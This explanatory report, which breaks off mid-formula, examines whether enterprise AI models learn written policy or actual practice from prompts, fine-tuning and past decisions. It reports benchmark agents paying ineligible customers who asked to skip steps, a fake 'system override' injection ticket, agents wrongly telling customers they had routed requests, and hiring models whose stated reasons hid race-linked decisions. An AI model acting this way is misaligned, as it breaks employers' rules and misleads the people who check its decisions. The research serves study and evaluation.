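# Stated policy and actual practice in the signals that train enterprise AI

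## What do stated policy, actual practice and training signal mean?

Companies that use artificial intelligence in their operations usually start from a general-purpose language model, which a laboratory has trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. The model contains no information about a particular company's approval limits, suppliers or habits, so the company has to supply it. The company can draw on its rulebooks, instructions written for the purpose, files of old decisions, recordings of employees at work and employees' corrections of the model's answers.

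An organization's stated policy is what it says should be done, in rules, codes, procedures and instructions. Its actual practice is what its people regularly do, whether or not a rule requires it. The two often coincide. Where they differ, a model that has learned the policy will handle a case differently from one that has learned the practice, and the organization may not know which kind it has.

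### An expense rule and 1,000 claims

In a hypothetical example, a company's expense policy requires approvers to reject any claim above $50 without a receipt. Of the 1,000 past claims in the company's records, 100 were for between $50 and $75 and had no receipt. The policy required approvers to reject all 100, but they paid 90. They followed the policy on the other 900 claims.

Disagreement cases are those in which the written rule and the usual practice give different answers. Only 100 of the 1,000 claims qualify, all of them small and without receipts. Approvers rejected ten of these and approved 90. Someone who knew only the policy would predict the right outcome for those ten and for the other 900 claims, or 910 in total. Someone who had watched the approvers, and concluded that they accept claims of up to $75 without a receipt, would get 990 right.

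Practice therefore includes following the policy as well as breaking it. The approvers' practice covers all 1,000 claims, and they follow the policy on nine in ten of them.

### Espoused theory and theory-in-use

The distinction is much older than language models. In 1971 Charles E. Brown, who was training administrators to carry out school reforms, asked Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, two American scholars of how organizations learn, how the trainees might become more effective. They began to suspect that the new ideas were not especially hard to learn, and that the trouble lay in the ideas already governing what people did. Gall (2001), in *Implications of Argyris & Schon's Theory in Practice*, quotes the central passage of their 1974 book, *Theory in Practice*. When someone asks a person how he would behave in a certain situation, he usually answers with his espoused theory, the one "to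 which he gives allegiance", but his theory-in-use governs his actions. The two may be incompatible, and he may not be aware of it.

*What Is An Organization That It May Learn?* (Argyris and Schön, 1996), the opening chapter of *Organizational Learning II*, treats espoused theory and theory-in-use as two forms of a "theory of action", which an organization can have as well as a person. A theory of action is a rule of the form "to bring about consequence C in situation S, do A". It rests on values that make C worth wanting and assumptions that make A a plausible way to get it. An espoused theory is the one people advance "to explain or justify a given pattern of activity", while a theory-in-use is the one "implicit in the performance" of that activity.

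For a $60 claim without a receipt, the espoused theory is that the company should pay only for what employees can document (C), so the approver should reject the claim (A). The file shows a different A, since approvers nearly always paid, but it doesn't show their C. They may have wanted to spare a colleague or clear the queue, or thought that chasing a $60 receipt costs more than it saves.

Even the A is less certain than it looks. Argyris and Schön argue that an observer has to construct a theory-in-use from conduct, and that the same conduct may support several constructions, each a hypothesis to test against further observation. In 1974 they compared this to working out principles of grammar from recorded speech. The 90 approvals fit the rule "pay anything up to $75", but they would fit "pay if you know the claimant" equally well if the ten rejected claims came from strangers. A model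 that learns from the file has to generalize from the same evidence, which doesn't guarantee that it will learn the rule the approvers were using.

Argyris and Schön warn that questionnaires and structured interviews, like any other way of asking people, yield the espoused theory. To find theories-in-use, they relied mainly on observation, especially tape recordings of conversations, but they also used a written exercise. One chief executive, whose firm was in serious financial trouble, had been urging his managers to be forthright with their staff. For the exercise, he wrote out a conversation about cost estimates, with his words in one column and his unspoken thoughts in the other. He wrote that he had told his colleague some costs could come down, while thinking that the colleague was missing the most important point. Argyris and Schön report that executives who do this exercise appear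 unaware of any discrepancy between what they espouse and how they behave. The executive wrote the dialogue from memory, and Argyris and Schön do not claim that anyone spoke those words, but the mismatch is present in his own account.

They give two reasons why a theory-in-use may stay unspoken. People may be unable to describe it, because they know more than they can put into words, or unwilling to discuss it, because admitting the gap would embarrass or threaten someone. Either could apply to an expense approver, and in either case a company's AI team that interviewed the approver would hear the stated policy instead of the actual practice.

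Argyris and Schön also claimed that nearly everyone falls back on the same defensive theory-in-use in difficult situations. That claim is more contestable. Argyris or his associates did the vast majority of the research on it, according to *Chris Argyris*, an online overview of his work. The distinction between what people espouse and what they do does not depend on that claim.

Espoused theory and theory-in-use correspond closely, though not perfectly, to policy and practice. Argyris and Schön count formal documents such as policy statements and job descriptions as espoused theory, and write that these "not infrequently" depart from what the organization does. But an espoused theory explains conduct, while a policy prescribes it. An approver who told an interviewer that the team lets small claims go would be espousing a theory that matches the practice and contradicts the rulebook. Stated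 policy therefore has to mean what the organization has laid down, not what an employee says when asked. Practice needs a similar limit because an organization's theory-in-use lies in patterns across its members' behavior. If one lenient approver had passed all 90 claims, calling the result "the company's practice" would be a stretch.

### Four ways a signal reaches a model

This report uses "training signal" broadly to mean any information an organization supplies to shape what a model does. The information may change the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, or it may only appear in the model's input.

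The simplest way to influence a model's answers is to add text to its input. A company can put its expense rule into a system prompt, the standing instructions that software places ahead of each user's request. The model's answer then depends on both the instructions and the expense claim. OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for developers, recommends supplying relevant context, clear instructions and a few examples of correct output from which the model can extrapolate. A company could use old expense decisions as examples. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so if someone deletes the rule from the prompt, it no longer affects later requests.

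Retrieval also adds text to the model's input, but a search chooses the text. When a request arrives, software searches the company's files and adds the passages it finds. Microsoft's *Copilot tuning overview* suggests this method for information that changes daily. In *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, deciding what to do with an invoice that does not match its purchase order. One procedure tolerates price differences below €250 from preferred suppliers, but a separate policy sends differences of any size on medical equipment to compliance. Past cases may also show experts repeatedly resolving the same mismatch in the same way. Kirchdorfer and colleagues warn that different agents may retrieve different fragments of this information, miss a rule that applies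 across departments, or rely on an outdated source. In the expense example, a search might return the policy, five old approvals of $60 claims, or some of each.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights using examples that the company assembles. Each example pairs an input, such as the details of a claim, with an answer, such as "approve", which is called the label. The training procedure computes how probable the model makes the label, adjusts the weights to raise that probability, and repeats this for all the examples. Afterwards the model no longer needs the examples in its input. The procedure does not check whether a label was correct under the policy, so if the approver paid a claim that the policy excluded, the model is still trained to answer "approve".

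Preference feedback also changes the weights, by way of comparisons. Somebody sees two answers to the same request and picks one. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out in two parts, developers first fit a reward function that turns people's choices into scores. They then train the model so that preferred answers become more probable and the others less so. The standard assumption about the choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

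e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Suppose reviewers favor paying over rejecting in 90 of 100 comparisons on small claims without receipts. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is then the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2, and training pushes the model toward paying.

Some methods skip the reward function and train directly on the comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls them direct alignment algorithms. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* describes one that takes a pair of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one non-preferred, and a setting that controls how closely the model keeps to its previous behavior. An approver who overrides a model's rejection unintentionally produces such a pair.

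Fine-tuning of either sort has become harder to buy from the largest vendors. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would wind down self-serve fine-tuning. New users no longer have access, and eligible existing customers can start jobs only until January 6, 2027. Microsoft paused new tuning requests in August 2026 while it moved the feature to another product, according to the notice in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Companies can still fine-tune models whose developers publish the weights, but those that depend on a big vendor will probably supply more of their rules and precedents as input text.

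That is one reason to count system prompts among the signals, although writing a prompt is not strictly training. Another is that many companies put their policy in the prompt, so a comparison of policy with practice that left prompts out would miss the main way policy reaches the model. Vendors don't always separate the two clearly either. Microsoft's guide for administrators lists "context tuning" beside "model tuning". The difference still matters, because a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, which may already encode something other than the company's policy.

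### The usual sorting of signals

People who build AI for companies tend to divide these signals in a particular way.

| Signal | In the expense example | What the usual sorting expects it to carry |
|---|---|---|
| Written policies | The rule on claims above $50 | Stated policy |
| Instructions and system prompts | The same rule, placed ahead of every request | Stated policy |
| Past decisions | The 1,000 claims and their outcomes | Actual practice |
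| Recorded work | Screen recordings of approvers handling claims | Actual practice |
| Labels and feedback | Approvers' corrections of the model's verdicts | Actual practice |

Garg, in *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity*, distinguishes rules, which tell an agent what should happen in general, from "decision traces", which record what happened in a specific case. Garg writes for a venture capital firm and is making the case for start-ups that would collect such traces, so this is a trade assumption and not a finding. Researchers hold similar views. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that AI systems receive the procedure, while the organization also relies on exceptions and judgments. They give the example of a policy of empathizing with upset customers before discussing a solution, which aggravates a customer who wants to hear a refund amount. In *Corporate Language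 Model (CLM)* (2026), the knowledge of how a firm's controllers decide what to approve is found in chat threads, voice notes and recorded calls.

These arguments are about where knowledge lies, and none includes a measurement of what a model learns from it. The evidence for recorded work is somewhat firmer. In *Trace2Policy*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, screens and keystrokes of two expert auditors at the logistics company SF Express and had a language model draft decision rules from them. Repeated comparison with the auditors' actual verdicts then revealed conventions that no document described, such as a "C:" at the start of a reviewer's comment to signal approval.

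The sorting is best treated as a hypothesis. If it holds, a model that has only the written rule should reject the 100 small claims without receipts, while a model that has learned from past decisions should pay most of them. The familiar account of Amazon's abandoned résumé-screening model, that it learned the company's hiring habits from old applications, rests on the same expectation.

There is reason for doubt even before any experiment, because some signals may carry both policy and practice. Approvers applied the policy to 900 of the 1,000 claims, so the record meant to show practice also contains many examples of the policy. Garg's example of a decision trace includes both the policy version in force and the executive who granted the exception. Policy documents can also reflect practice. Argyris and Schön class policies and guidelines with files and records as artifacts that "describe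 existing patterns of activity and serve as guides to future action". If a manager wrote the $75 tolerance into next year's expense guide because approvers had applied it for years, a model could learn the practice from a policy document.

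## What does a model learn from written policies and system prompts?

A company can put its written policy in the prompt each time a model handles a case, or it can train the model on the policy text beforehand. Recent tests have found many agents that break rules included in their prompts, even though the first method should be the easier one. If the prompt says that claims above $50 need a receipt, a model will often reject a $60 claim without one, but it may still approve it.

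### Agents that had the rule and still failed

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) tests customer-support agents at two fictional companies, an airline and a firm that sells access to language models. The model that builds each agent never sees the company's list of true support rules. Instead, it gets the company's documents and team chats, which mix the current rules with outdated drafts, superseded versions and ordinary office talk. The airline starts with more than 10,000 documents and chats, and only a small fraction contain a rule that matters.

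This model, the builder, reads the material and writes a support agent, which consists of the prompts, notes and code that a second model runs on. The agent talks to simulated customers and acts in a ticketing system, where it can issue refunds or disable access keys. The policies change over several stages, and the builder has to update the agent each time. The benchmark has 668 tickets, and the experiments produced 15,571 conversations. A program compares the final state of the ticketing system with the outcome the hidden rules require, so a fluent reply earns no credit. Many tickets come in pairs with the same opening message but different correct outcomes, so an agent that guesses a default answer fails at least one ticket in each pair.

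This design separates failures where the builder lost the rule, so the agent never had it, from failures where the rule was in the agent's files and the agent failed anyway. To confirm that the rule was there, a judging model had to quote it word for word. The second kind of failure was more common in every part of the benchmark. At the airline, agents that had every rule a ticket required still failed about four tickets in ten.

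In some of these failures, the agent didn't have the facts it needed. For example, it never asked the customer for a detail the rule depended on, or it guessed what to enter in a field. Others were plain breaches of policy. When customers who did not qualify for a payment politely asked the agent to skip the usual steps, roughly nine in ten agents paid, even when the rule against it was in their files. But no agent issued the $500 travel credit demanded by a fake "system override" in another ticket, even in the 27 runs where the builder had left out the rule against obeying such messages.

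Devanathan and colleagues attribute the refusals to the underlying model's safety training and the payouts to its bias towards being helpful. If they are right, the model's earlier training mattered more on these tickets than whether the agent had the company's rule. Most of the few agents that refused polite requests were from builds with a checklist of conditions to verify before any payment. So the form of a policy may matter as well as its content, and agents seem more likely to follow a rule they have to check step by step than the same rule written as a paragraph of prose.

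Old versions of a policy are another problem. When the agent had all the necessary rules, it resolved about seven in ten airline tickets, but only about one in three when its files also held six or more superseded versions. This is a correlation, and tickets whose rules have changed many times may simply be harder. Still, few companies delete every old version of a policy, so an agent that searches a company's files is likely to search outdated policies too.

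### What happens when the policy is silent

In the same benchmark, Devanathan and colleagues tested the effect of missing rules by rewriting the model-access firm's documents in several ways for 67 of its tickets. When they deleted decisive clauses from two rules, pass rates fell by a median of 15 percentage points compared with the complete documents, much more than when they split rules across several pages. Adding clearly dated drafts that contradicted the current rules, or dozens of irrelevant documents, did not reduce accuracy.

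One of the deleted clauses named the team that owns audit log exports. Without it, the correct response was to leave the team field alone or hand the ticket to a human. Agents from six of the seven builders failed all of these tickets. They sent the requests to "Eng Platform", a team named only in a retired note that was explicitly out of date, and told the customers they had done so.

A model learns nothing about a case from a policy that doesn't cover it, but it still produces an answer. Here the agents based their answer on the nearest text they could find, not on the policy in force. They couldn't have drawn on actual practice either, because the firm is fictional and has no employees whose habits a model could pick up.

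A real company has gaps in its written policies and habits for handling them. Suppose the expense policy covers missing receipts but not receipts in a language that nobody in the office reads, and approvers have always accepted these with a short note from the claimant. A model that has only the rulebook has no access to that habit. It might reject the claim, pay it, or apply a discontinued travel guideline that mentions foreign receipts. An auditor who checked its decisions against the rulebook would find no violation, because no rule covers these receipts.

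The evidence for this is narrow, since it comes from two altered rules and one underlying model, and each builder made only one attempt. The designers also chose what counted as the correct answer, and an employee in the same position might just ask a colleague. But real policies probably leave more open than their owners suppose. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) wanted to test when an assistant should look something up instead of answering from the policy. They took real statutes and internal policy texts, added tools that an assistant could use, and had two commercial models independently pick the right action for each request. The models agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.47 on one set of items and 0.40 on another (kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement). The researchers concluded that they had assumed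 a boundary that the texts did not contain.

### Familiar and unfamiliar policies

They then built a test in which a program computes the right answer. The model they studied has 27 billion parameters and serves as an assistant for Korean businesses. It reads a policy, a list of tools, notes on the session and a customer's request. Then it chooses one of seven actions: answer, ask for a missing fact, ask for confirmation, use one tool, use several tools, escalate to a human, or refuse.

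Each item has a set of hidden facts, such as whether the policy prohibits the request or whether some necessary fact is missing. The program checks its rules in a fixed order and returns the first action whose conditions hold. Other models turned the facts into realistic text without seeing the answer. In both items of one published pair, a customer asks how a life insurance claim is going, and only the session notes differ. One version lists the status as not specified, so the assistant should look it up, while the other lists document review as in progress, so the assistant should simply answer.

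Writing out its reasoning before deciding made no detectable difference to the model's accuracy on policies like those it had trained on. Over 2,800 items, it scored 93.5% when it reasoned first, typically in about 540 tokens (short pieces of text), and 94.1% when it gave its decision immediately as a single token. Han and colleagues describe this as a failure to find a difference, not proof that the two methods are equally accurate.

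On 300 items with policies it had not seen, the model scored 70.7% without reasoning and 88.0% with it, a gain of 17.3 points (95% interval 12.3 to 23.0). The gain was larger on 30 matched pairs like the insurance example, where the model got both halves right in 36.7% of pairs without reasoning and 80.0% with it. Getting both right is a stricter test, because the model has to respond to the one fact that changed.

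The policy was in the prompt throughout, so access to it doesn't explain the difference. Plausibly, a model with plenty of training on one kind of policy can recognize the right decision from the general look of a case, but has to work through the conditions when the policy is unfamiliar. The study doesn't test that explanation directly. If it is correct, a high score on familiar policies is weak evidence that the model is applying the text in the prompt, and a company that amends a long-standing rule can't assume that the model will follow the new wording. There is some related evidence from the airline agents. Those that searched the raw documents scored 11 to 13 points lower on changed rules than on new ones, although the old copies still in the files may explain that.

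Han and colleagues also tested whether extra training could replace reasoning. They added training examples on three distinctions, such as when to use a tool and when to ask for confirmation first. Accuracy on two of the three was 17.5 and 20.0 points higher than after training on the same amount of random company data. Accuracy on the third barely changed, perhaps because the model already handled it well. The gain was 4.4 points, with an interval from −3.7 to 12.6, on a distinction the examples left out, when to refuse and when to escalate, so they could not show that the training had carried over.

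These results come from one 27-billion-parameter model and a family of constructed policies. The researchers acknowledge that high scores on their test may not carry over to the policies that actual businesses write. Within those limits, the effect of reasoning looks solid. It was 21.8 points when they had different models rewrite 248 of the scenarios, and 20.8 points when they dropped two groups of items that a crude word-matching program could partly solve.

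### Anti-discrimination statements in hiring prompts

Reasoning does not always make a model follow a written instruction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) studied most large employers' ban on discrimination in hiring. The models they tested read real résumés and decided whether to interview the candidate. Each résumé appeared more than once, with names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White candidate, or a man or woman, so any difference in interview rates had to come from those signals.

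Every prompt in the main comparisons included one of four anti-discrimination statements. The shortest was a reminder that discriminating by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal, and the longest was several paragraphs on fair hiring. One explicitly ruled out discrimination for or against historically disadvantaged groups.

The statements appeared to work in a bare prompt, where the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real hiring prompt would have, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With the same statements in place, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta and asked for a yes or no. The gaps always favored Black candidates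 over White ones and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description didn't eliminate the gaps.

The statement was enough to prevent bias in a simple test but not in a realistic one. It may still have reduced bias in the realistic test, but all the realistic prompts contained a statement, so the results show only the bias that remained. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current models.

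Asking the model for a short explanation before its decision removed the racial gap in the Meta prompt, but the gap came back when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations by keyword and had another model review them, and found no mention of race or gender in any of the biased conditions. They looked most closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. In one case, it judged "Tamika Williams" worth interviewing, citing 20 years' experience and an engineering degree, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly citing a mainly government and military background.

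Either explanation would pass a check against the anti-discrimination policy. The breach shows only when someone compares the two decisions. Argyris and Schön found a similar mismatch in executives, who described their conduct as matching their principles when it did not. The written policy shaped the model's stated reasons, or at least did not conflict with them, but something else shaped its choices. Karvonen and Marks found further evidence of this other influence when they edited the models' internal representations of race and gender, which reduced the gaps between groups to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1.

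Models' tendencies in hiring do not necessarily come from employers' practice. Field experiments in the United States have found hiring gaps in favor of White applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models with a method from those experiments. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favored White applicants by 2.12 points, while every model from 2024 or later showed either no gap or one of up to 3.01 points in favor of Black applicants. The direction also depends on the setting. In a test for Singapore, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that models favored résumés with hobbies, languages and other details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. A company that writes a rule into a prompt is adding it to the model's existing tendencies, which may match neither the company's policy nor its practice.

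### Training on the text of a policy

If a rule in the prompt competes with tendencies in the weights, an obvious response is to put the rule into the weights too, by training the model on the employee handbook. Whether that works depends on a distinction that Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, express as two losses. A loss is a quantity that training tries to reduce, and it falls as the model makes the desired text more probable. In terms of the expense example, the two are:

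- **Learning the rule:** −log p(text of the rule | name of the rule)
- **Learning to apply it:** −log p(decision | name of the rule, details of the claim)

Training on a handbook reduces the first loss, and the model gets better at producing the sentence about claims above $50 when someone asks for the expense policy. The formula for that loss doesn't include any claims or decisions. Both losses depend on the same weights, so learning the rule could also make the model better at applying it, but this isn't guaranteed.

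Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested midtraining on models of up to 110 billion parameters in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*. Midtraining means training a model on documents after its general training and before it learns to act as an assistant. The researchers generated memos, blog posts and other documents about a fictional shipping world in which AI clerks assign crews to voyages. The clerks follow a charter that tells them to decide by skill, recent workload and similar criteria, and never by price. After training the models on these documents, the researchers fine-tuned them on 8,192 sample assignments.

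In the first experiment, the crew that the charter called for was also the cheapest in every sample assignment, so the samples alone could not show which principle determined the choice. The researchers then tested the models on cases where the two crews differed. A 12-billion-parameter model chose the charter's crew 22% of the time before training on the charter documents and 65% of the time afterward.

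About half of those documents contained worked examples, in which a clerk compares named crews and applies a clause to them. When the researchers replaced these with an equal quantity of prose about the charter, the figure fell to 37%, leaving 15 of the original 43 points of improvement. Most of the benefit of training on the policy documents therefore depended on the examples in them.

In a second experiment, the sample assignments showed how to follow only five of the charter's seven clauses. The models learned those five almost perfectly whether or not they had seen the charter documents. Seeing the documents raised compliance with the other two clauses, which appeared only there, from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses. In a separate experiment with an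 invented version of Python, models followed the rules missing from the fine-tuning examples less often as fine-tuning continued.

Forgetting doesn't fully explain the weak results. In one variant, the model wrote out its reasoning and sometimes quoted charter phrases that it could only have seen in the training documents, then chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had lost track of some rules or was ignoring them. They also tested reminders at the time of use. Telling the 27-billion-parameter model to follow the charter, by name, made no significant difference, but giving it the full text of the rules did, even though it had already trained on 190 million tokens of ordinary text and documents about the charter. Most conditions had only one training run, and the researchers expect that the leading laboratories have better methods than theirs.

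Cook and colleagues appear to have reached the opposite conclusion. According to their subtitle, an instruction is worth 100 examples. The instructions in their main experiment were short, randomly generated Python functions that turn one whole number into another. They first trained a model on the code of 100 functions, with 30 worked examples of each, and then on the code of another 100 functions without examples. They then tested whether the model could work out the results of the second set without being shown the code again.

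The models could learn a function from its code to some extent. For Qwen3-14B, seeing the code in training was about as useful as seeing up to 100 worked examples of the function. But both the models shown code and those shown examples had already gone through a first stage of training on 3,000 worked examples of other functions. Without that stage, the code taught them almost nothing they could use. Even with it, Qwen3-14B got only 37% of the answers right on average, and putting the code in the prompt was still more reliable. The models also learned better from code than from descriptions in ordinary language, the form companies use for their policies, though the difference was smaller for larger models.

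The two studies agree more than their titles suggest, since both found that rules alone teach a model little about applying them and that demonstrations make the rules much more useful. The efficiency that Cook and colleagues report applies to adding one more rule after the model has learned from many others how to act on that sort of text. Their models had 100 functions to learn this from, while the models in the shipping experiment had at most five other clauses.

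The tasks also differ in whether another rule competes with the intended one, which probably matters. An invented function has one correct output and no competing rule. In the first shipping experiment, a model could get every sample assignment right by picking the cheapest crew, and models without the charter documents mostly kept doing so. A company's rules often face similar competition from goals such as closing the case quickly or keeping the customer happy. This explanation fits the results but is untested, because nobody has yet run the two training methods on the same set of rules.

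*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) supports the idea that descriptions are most useful when combined with examples. The researchers trained GPT-4o on descriptions of fictional chatbots, without any sample dialogue. One chatbot always replies in German, and another uses words that begin with vowels. After seeing some German replies, GPT-4o could often identify itself as the German-speaking chatbot, but it struggled to name the others. When the researchers then trained it on answers with a growing share of words that begin with vowels, it took up the habit more fully than a copy that had never seen the descriptions.

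Descriptions can also correct for a poor set of examples. Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o new ciphers that replace each letter with another a fixed distance along the alphabet. Training on examples that overrepresented a few distances gave uneven results. Training on both the code implementing the cipher and the same lopsided examples worked better than either alone. Similarly, if a company has thousands of routine expense claims and very few unusual ones, adding the written rule to the training data might help a model handle the unusual ones.

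For the expense rule, training on the handbook alone would probably produce a model that can recite the $50 limit but applies it unreliably. The company would also need worked examples. Examples written from the rulebook would teach the stated policy. Old claims are a cheaper source, but 90 of the 100 small claims without receipts were approved, so a model trained on them would probably learn to approve most such claims.

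## What does a model learn from past decisions?

Training on past decisions is a form of supervised learning in which each example's label is the decision someone made. The model learns to estimate how probable each possible decision is, given the recorded facts of the case.

The written rule doesn't appear in these examples. It affects them only indirectly, through the decisions of approvers who followed it. If the company wants the model to follow the rule itself, someone has to put the rule in the input or, before training, correct the decisions that broke it.

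Hüllermeier (2021), in *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making*, argues that standard machine learning methods are better suited to predicting facts than to making decisions. The weather doesn't depend on the forecast, so old weather records contain the right answers, but no comparable fact settles whether an approver should have paid a claim. Hüllermeier writes that past decisions are probably not the best ones and tend to reflect the preferences of whoever made them.

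### What the expense claims teach

Suppose the file records only the amount and whether there was a receipt, so that the 100 small claims without receipts look alike to the model. Let p be its estimate of the probability of approval. Approvers paid 90 of these claims and rejected ten, so the usual loss is

−90 log p − 10 log(1 − p).

The loss is lowest where 90/p = 10/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9. The model's best estimate is the share of claims that approvers paid.

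If approvers accept 90 of 100 claims that should have been rejected under the policy, a model that learns from those decisions and always outputs the likelier one will approve all 100. It agrees with the approvers on 90 claims, and no other single answer would do better. The model treats the ten rejections, the only decisions that complied with the policy, as noise, so it breaks the rule more often than the approvers did.

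Language models often instead pick an answer at random, in proportion to its probability. The model would then approve about 90 claims and reject about ten, but not the same ten that the approvers rejected. On average, it would agree with the approvers on 82 claims (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

If the approvers had paid only 40 of the 100 claims, p would be 0.4, and a model that outputs the more likely decision would reject them all. Its decisions would match the written rule exactly, although nobody gave it the rule and the approvers broke it 40 times. But a small change in the data could reverse this result, since raising the number of approvals from 49 to 51 would switch the model from rejecting every claim to approving every claim.

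A real language model won't follow this arithmetic exactly. As the hiring tests showed, models bring tendencies from their earlier training, which could pull the estimate away from the share in the file. The model also has to generalize to claims unlike any it has seen. If the file contains no claims between $75 and $90 that lack receipts, it holds no evidence of what approvers would have done with an $80 claim that lacked one.

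### When the file records seniority

The calculation changes if the file includes another fact that influenced the approvers. Suppose it records each claimant's seniority, and the 90 paid claims came from senior staff while the ten rejected ones came from junior staff. The rejections are then no longer noise, because a model can match all 100 decisions by paying senior staff's claims and rejecting junior staff's. This rule appears in no policy, and the approvers might not admit to it.

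Seniority matters even more in the version where approvers paid only 40 of the 100 claims. Suppose they paid 38 of the 50 claims from senior staff but only two of the 50 from junior staff. Without the seniority column, the model rejects every claim and appears to follow the policy. With the column, it estimates a 76% chance of approval for senior staff and 4% for junior staff. It therefore approves all 50 senior claims, including 12 that approvers had rejected, and rejects all 50 junior ones, which favors senior staff more consistently than the approvers did.

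Deleting the column may not help much, because a job title or the price of a hotel room can reveal seniority too.

The file may also lack facts that the approvers knew. One approver might have phoned the claimant, and another might have rejected a claim because the team's budget had run out. Hüllermeier gives the example of a study program with limited places, where the decision on one applicant depends on who else applied. When a model processes one case at a time, decisions like these look random, even though the people who made them had reasons.

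### Policy capturing

Psychologists were fitting equations to people's decisions decades before companies trained language models on such decisions. *Creating Mathematical Models of Judgment Processes* describes one use, a computer system for matching US Air Force personnel to jobs. The planners needed a number for the value of putting each person in each job. They could ask policy makers to state how much each fact should count, or they could ask them to rate a series of cases and then fit a regression equation to the ratings. The second method is called policy capturing. The Brunswik Society (2022), an association of researchers who study judgment, traces the term to the early 1960s and to work connected with Lackland Air Force Base. "Policy" here means a person's usual way of weighing the facts, so the method captures actual practice rather than stated policy.

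The simplest equation is a weighted sum. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, showed how to turn its coefficients into shares of importance that add up to 1. The share for fact i is

w_i = β_i r_i / R²,

where β_i is the fact's standardized regression coefficient, r_i is its correlation with the person's judgments, and R is the correlation between those judgments and the equation's predictions. Hoffman also asked each judge to divide 100 points among the facts according to how much each had mattered. In Argyris and Schön's terms, this compares an espoused theory with a theory-in-use inferred from conduct.

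The results varied from person to person. Two people judged the intelligence of 100 others from nine pieces of information. One reported weights close to those in the equation, while the other's differed noticeably, especially on three of the nine. A psychologist who rated sociability described an elaborate method in which some scores mattered only in combination. Hoffman built an equation to match that description, and its predictions correlated at 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while those of a plain weighted sum correlated at 0.91. The psychologist had also overrated the importance of the combinations, but Hoffman warned against generalizing from one person.

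In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) had two stockbrokers rate 128 hypothetical companies using 11 factors. The first broker had chosen the factors and gave an elaborate reason for each, yet only six had a significant effect of their own on his ratings. He had recruited the second broker as someone with a similar approach, but the correlation between their ratings was only 0.32. By one measure of importance, the first broker's stated weights were extremely close to those inferred from his ratings, and the second broker's were less accurate. By another measure, both brokers' stated weights were far off.

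Whether people know how much weight they give each fact depends partly on how a researcher measures importance. This is harder to measure in real files, where the facts tend to be correlated. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* reports that different measures often disagree when this happens. For example, if senior staff also submit the larger claims, it may be difficult to tell whether approvers were responding to seniority or to the amount.

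*Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights* (John and Edwards, 1978) disputes the view that people have little insight into how they weigh factors in a judgment. John and Edwards taught 17 people to price diamonds from cut, color, clarity and carat weight, giving the true price after each of 100 attempts. The weights they then stated produced prices close to those from the true weights. John and Edwards took this as strong evidence that people are aware of their own thinking. But in their first experiment, with nine students, an equation fitted to each student's last 50 estimates matched those estimates better than the student's stated weights did. The median correlations were 0.80 for the equations and about 0.7 for the stated weights.

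The diamond task also made it easier for the students to describe their own practice accurately. They had just learned a pricing formula and, unlike some expense approvers, had no reason to hide how they used it. The studies don't justify assuming that approvers would misdescribe their practice, but a company that has records of past decisions shouldn't rely on interviews alone.

An equation that predicts someone's decisions may not describe how they make them. Hoffman called such equations "paramorphic", a word from mineralogy, where two crystals can share a chemical formula but differ in structure. For positive numbers, X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY) always give the same answer, so no set of judgments could show which one a person was calculating. Different rules could also fit the same expense file, which is a more practical problem because they can give different answers on the next claim.

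### Models that outperform the people they copy

People don't always give the same answer when they get the same facts, as an equation would. *Noise and SJT* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes 1 − R² as a measure of this inconsistency, because it is the part of the variation in someone's judgments that the recorded facts don't account for. It would also include the effect of any facts the person used that are missing from the record. If some of this unexplained variation comes from tiredness or distraction, an equation fitted to a person's judgments might be more accurate than the person.

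Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each used 11 scores from a personality questionnaire to rate how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses, and then compared the ratings and the equation's predictions with those diagnoses. The equation was more accurate for 86% of the psychologists. When Goldberg fitted it to a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, it was still more accurate in 72% of comparisons. But the average correlation with the diagnoses rose only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31.

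Goldberg used an existing formula to explain the gain:

- **Accuracy of the judge:** G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)
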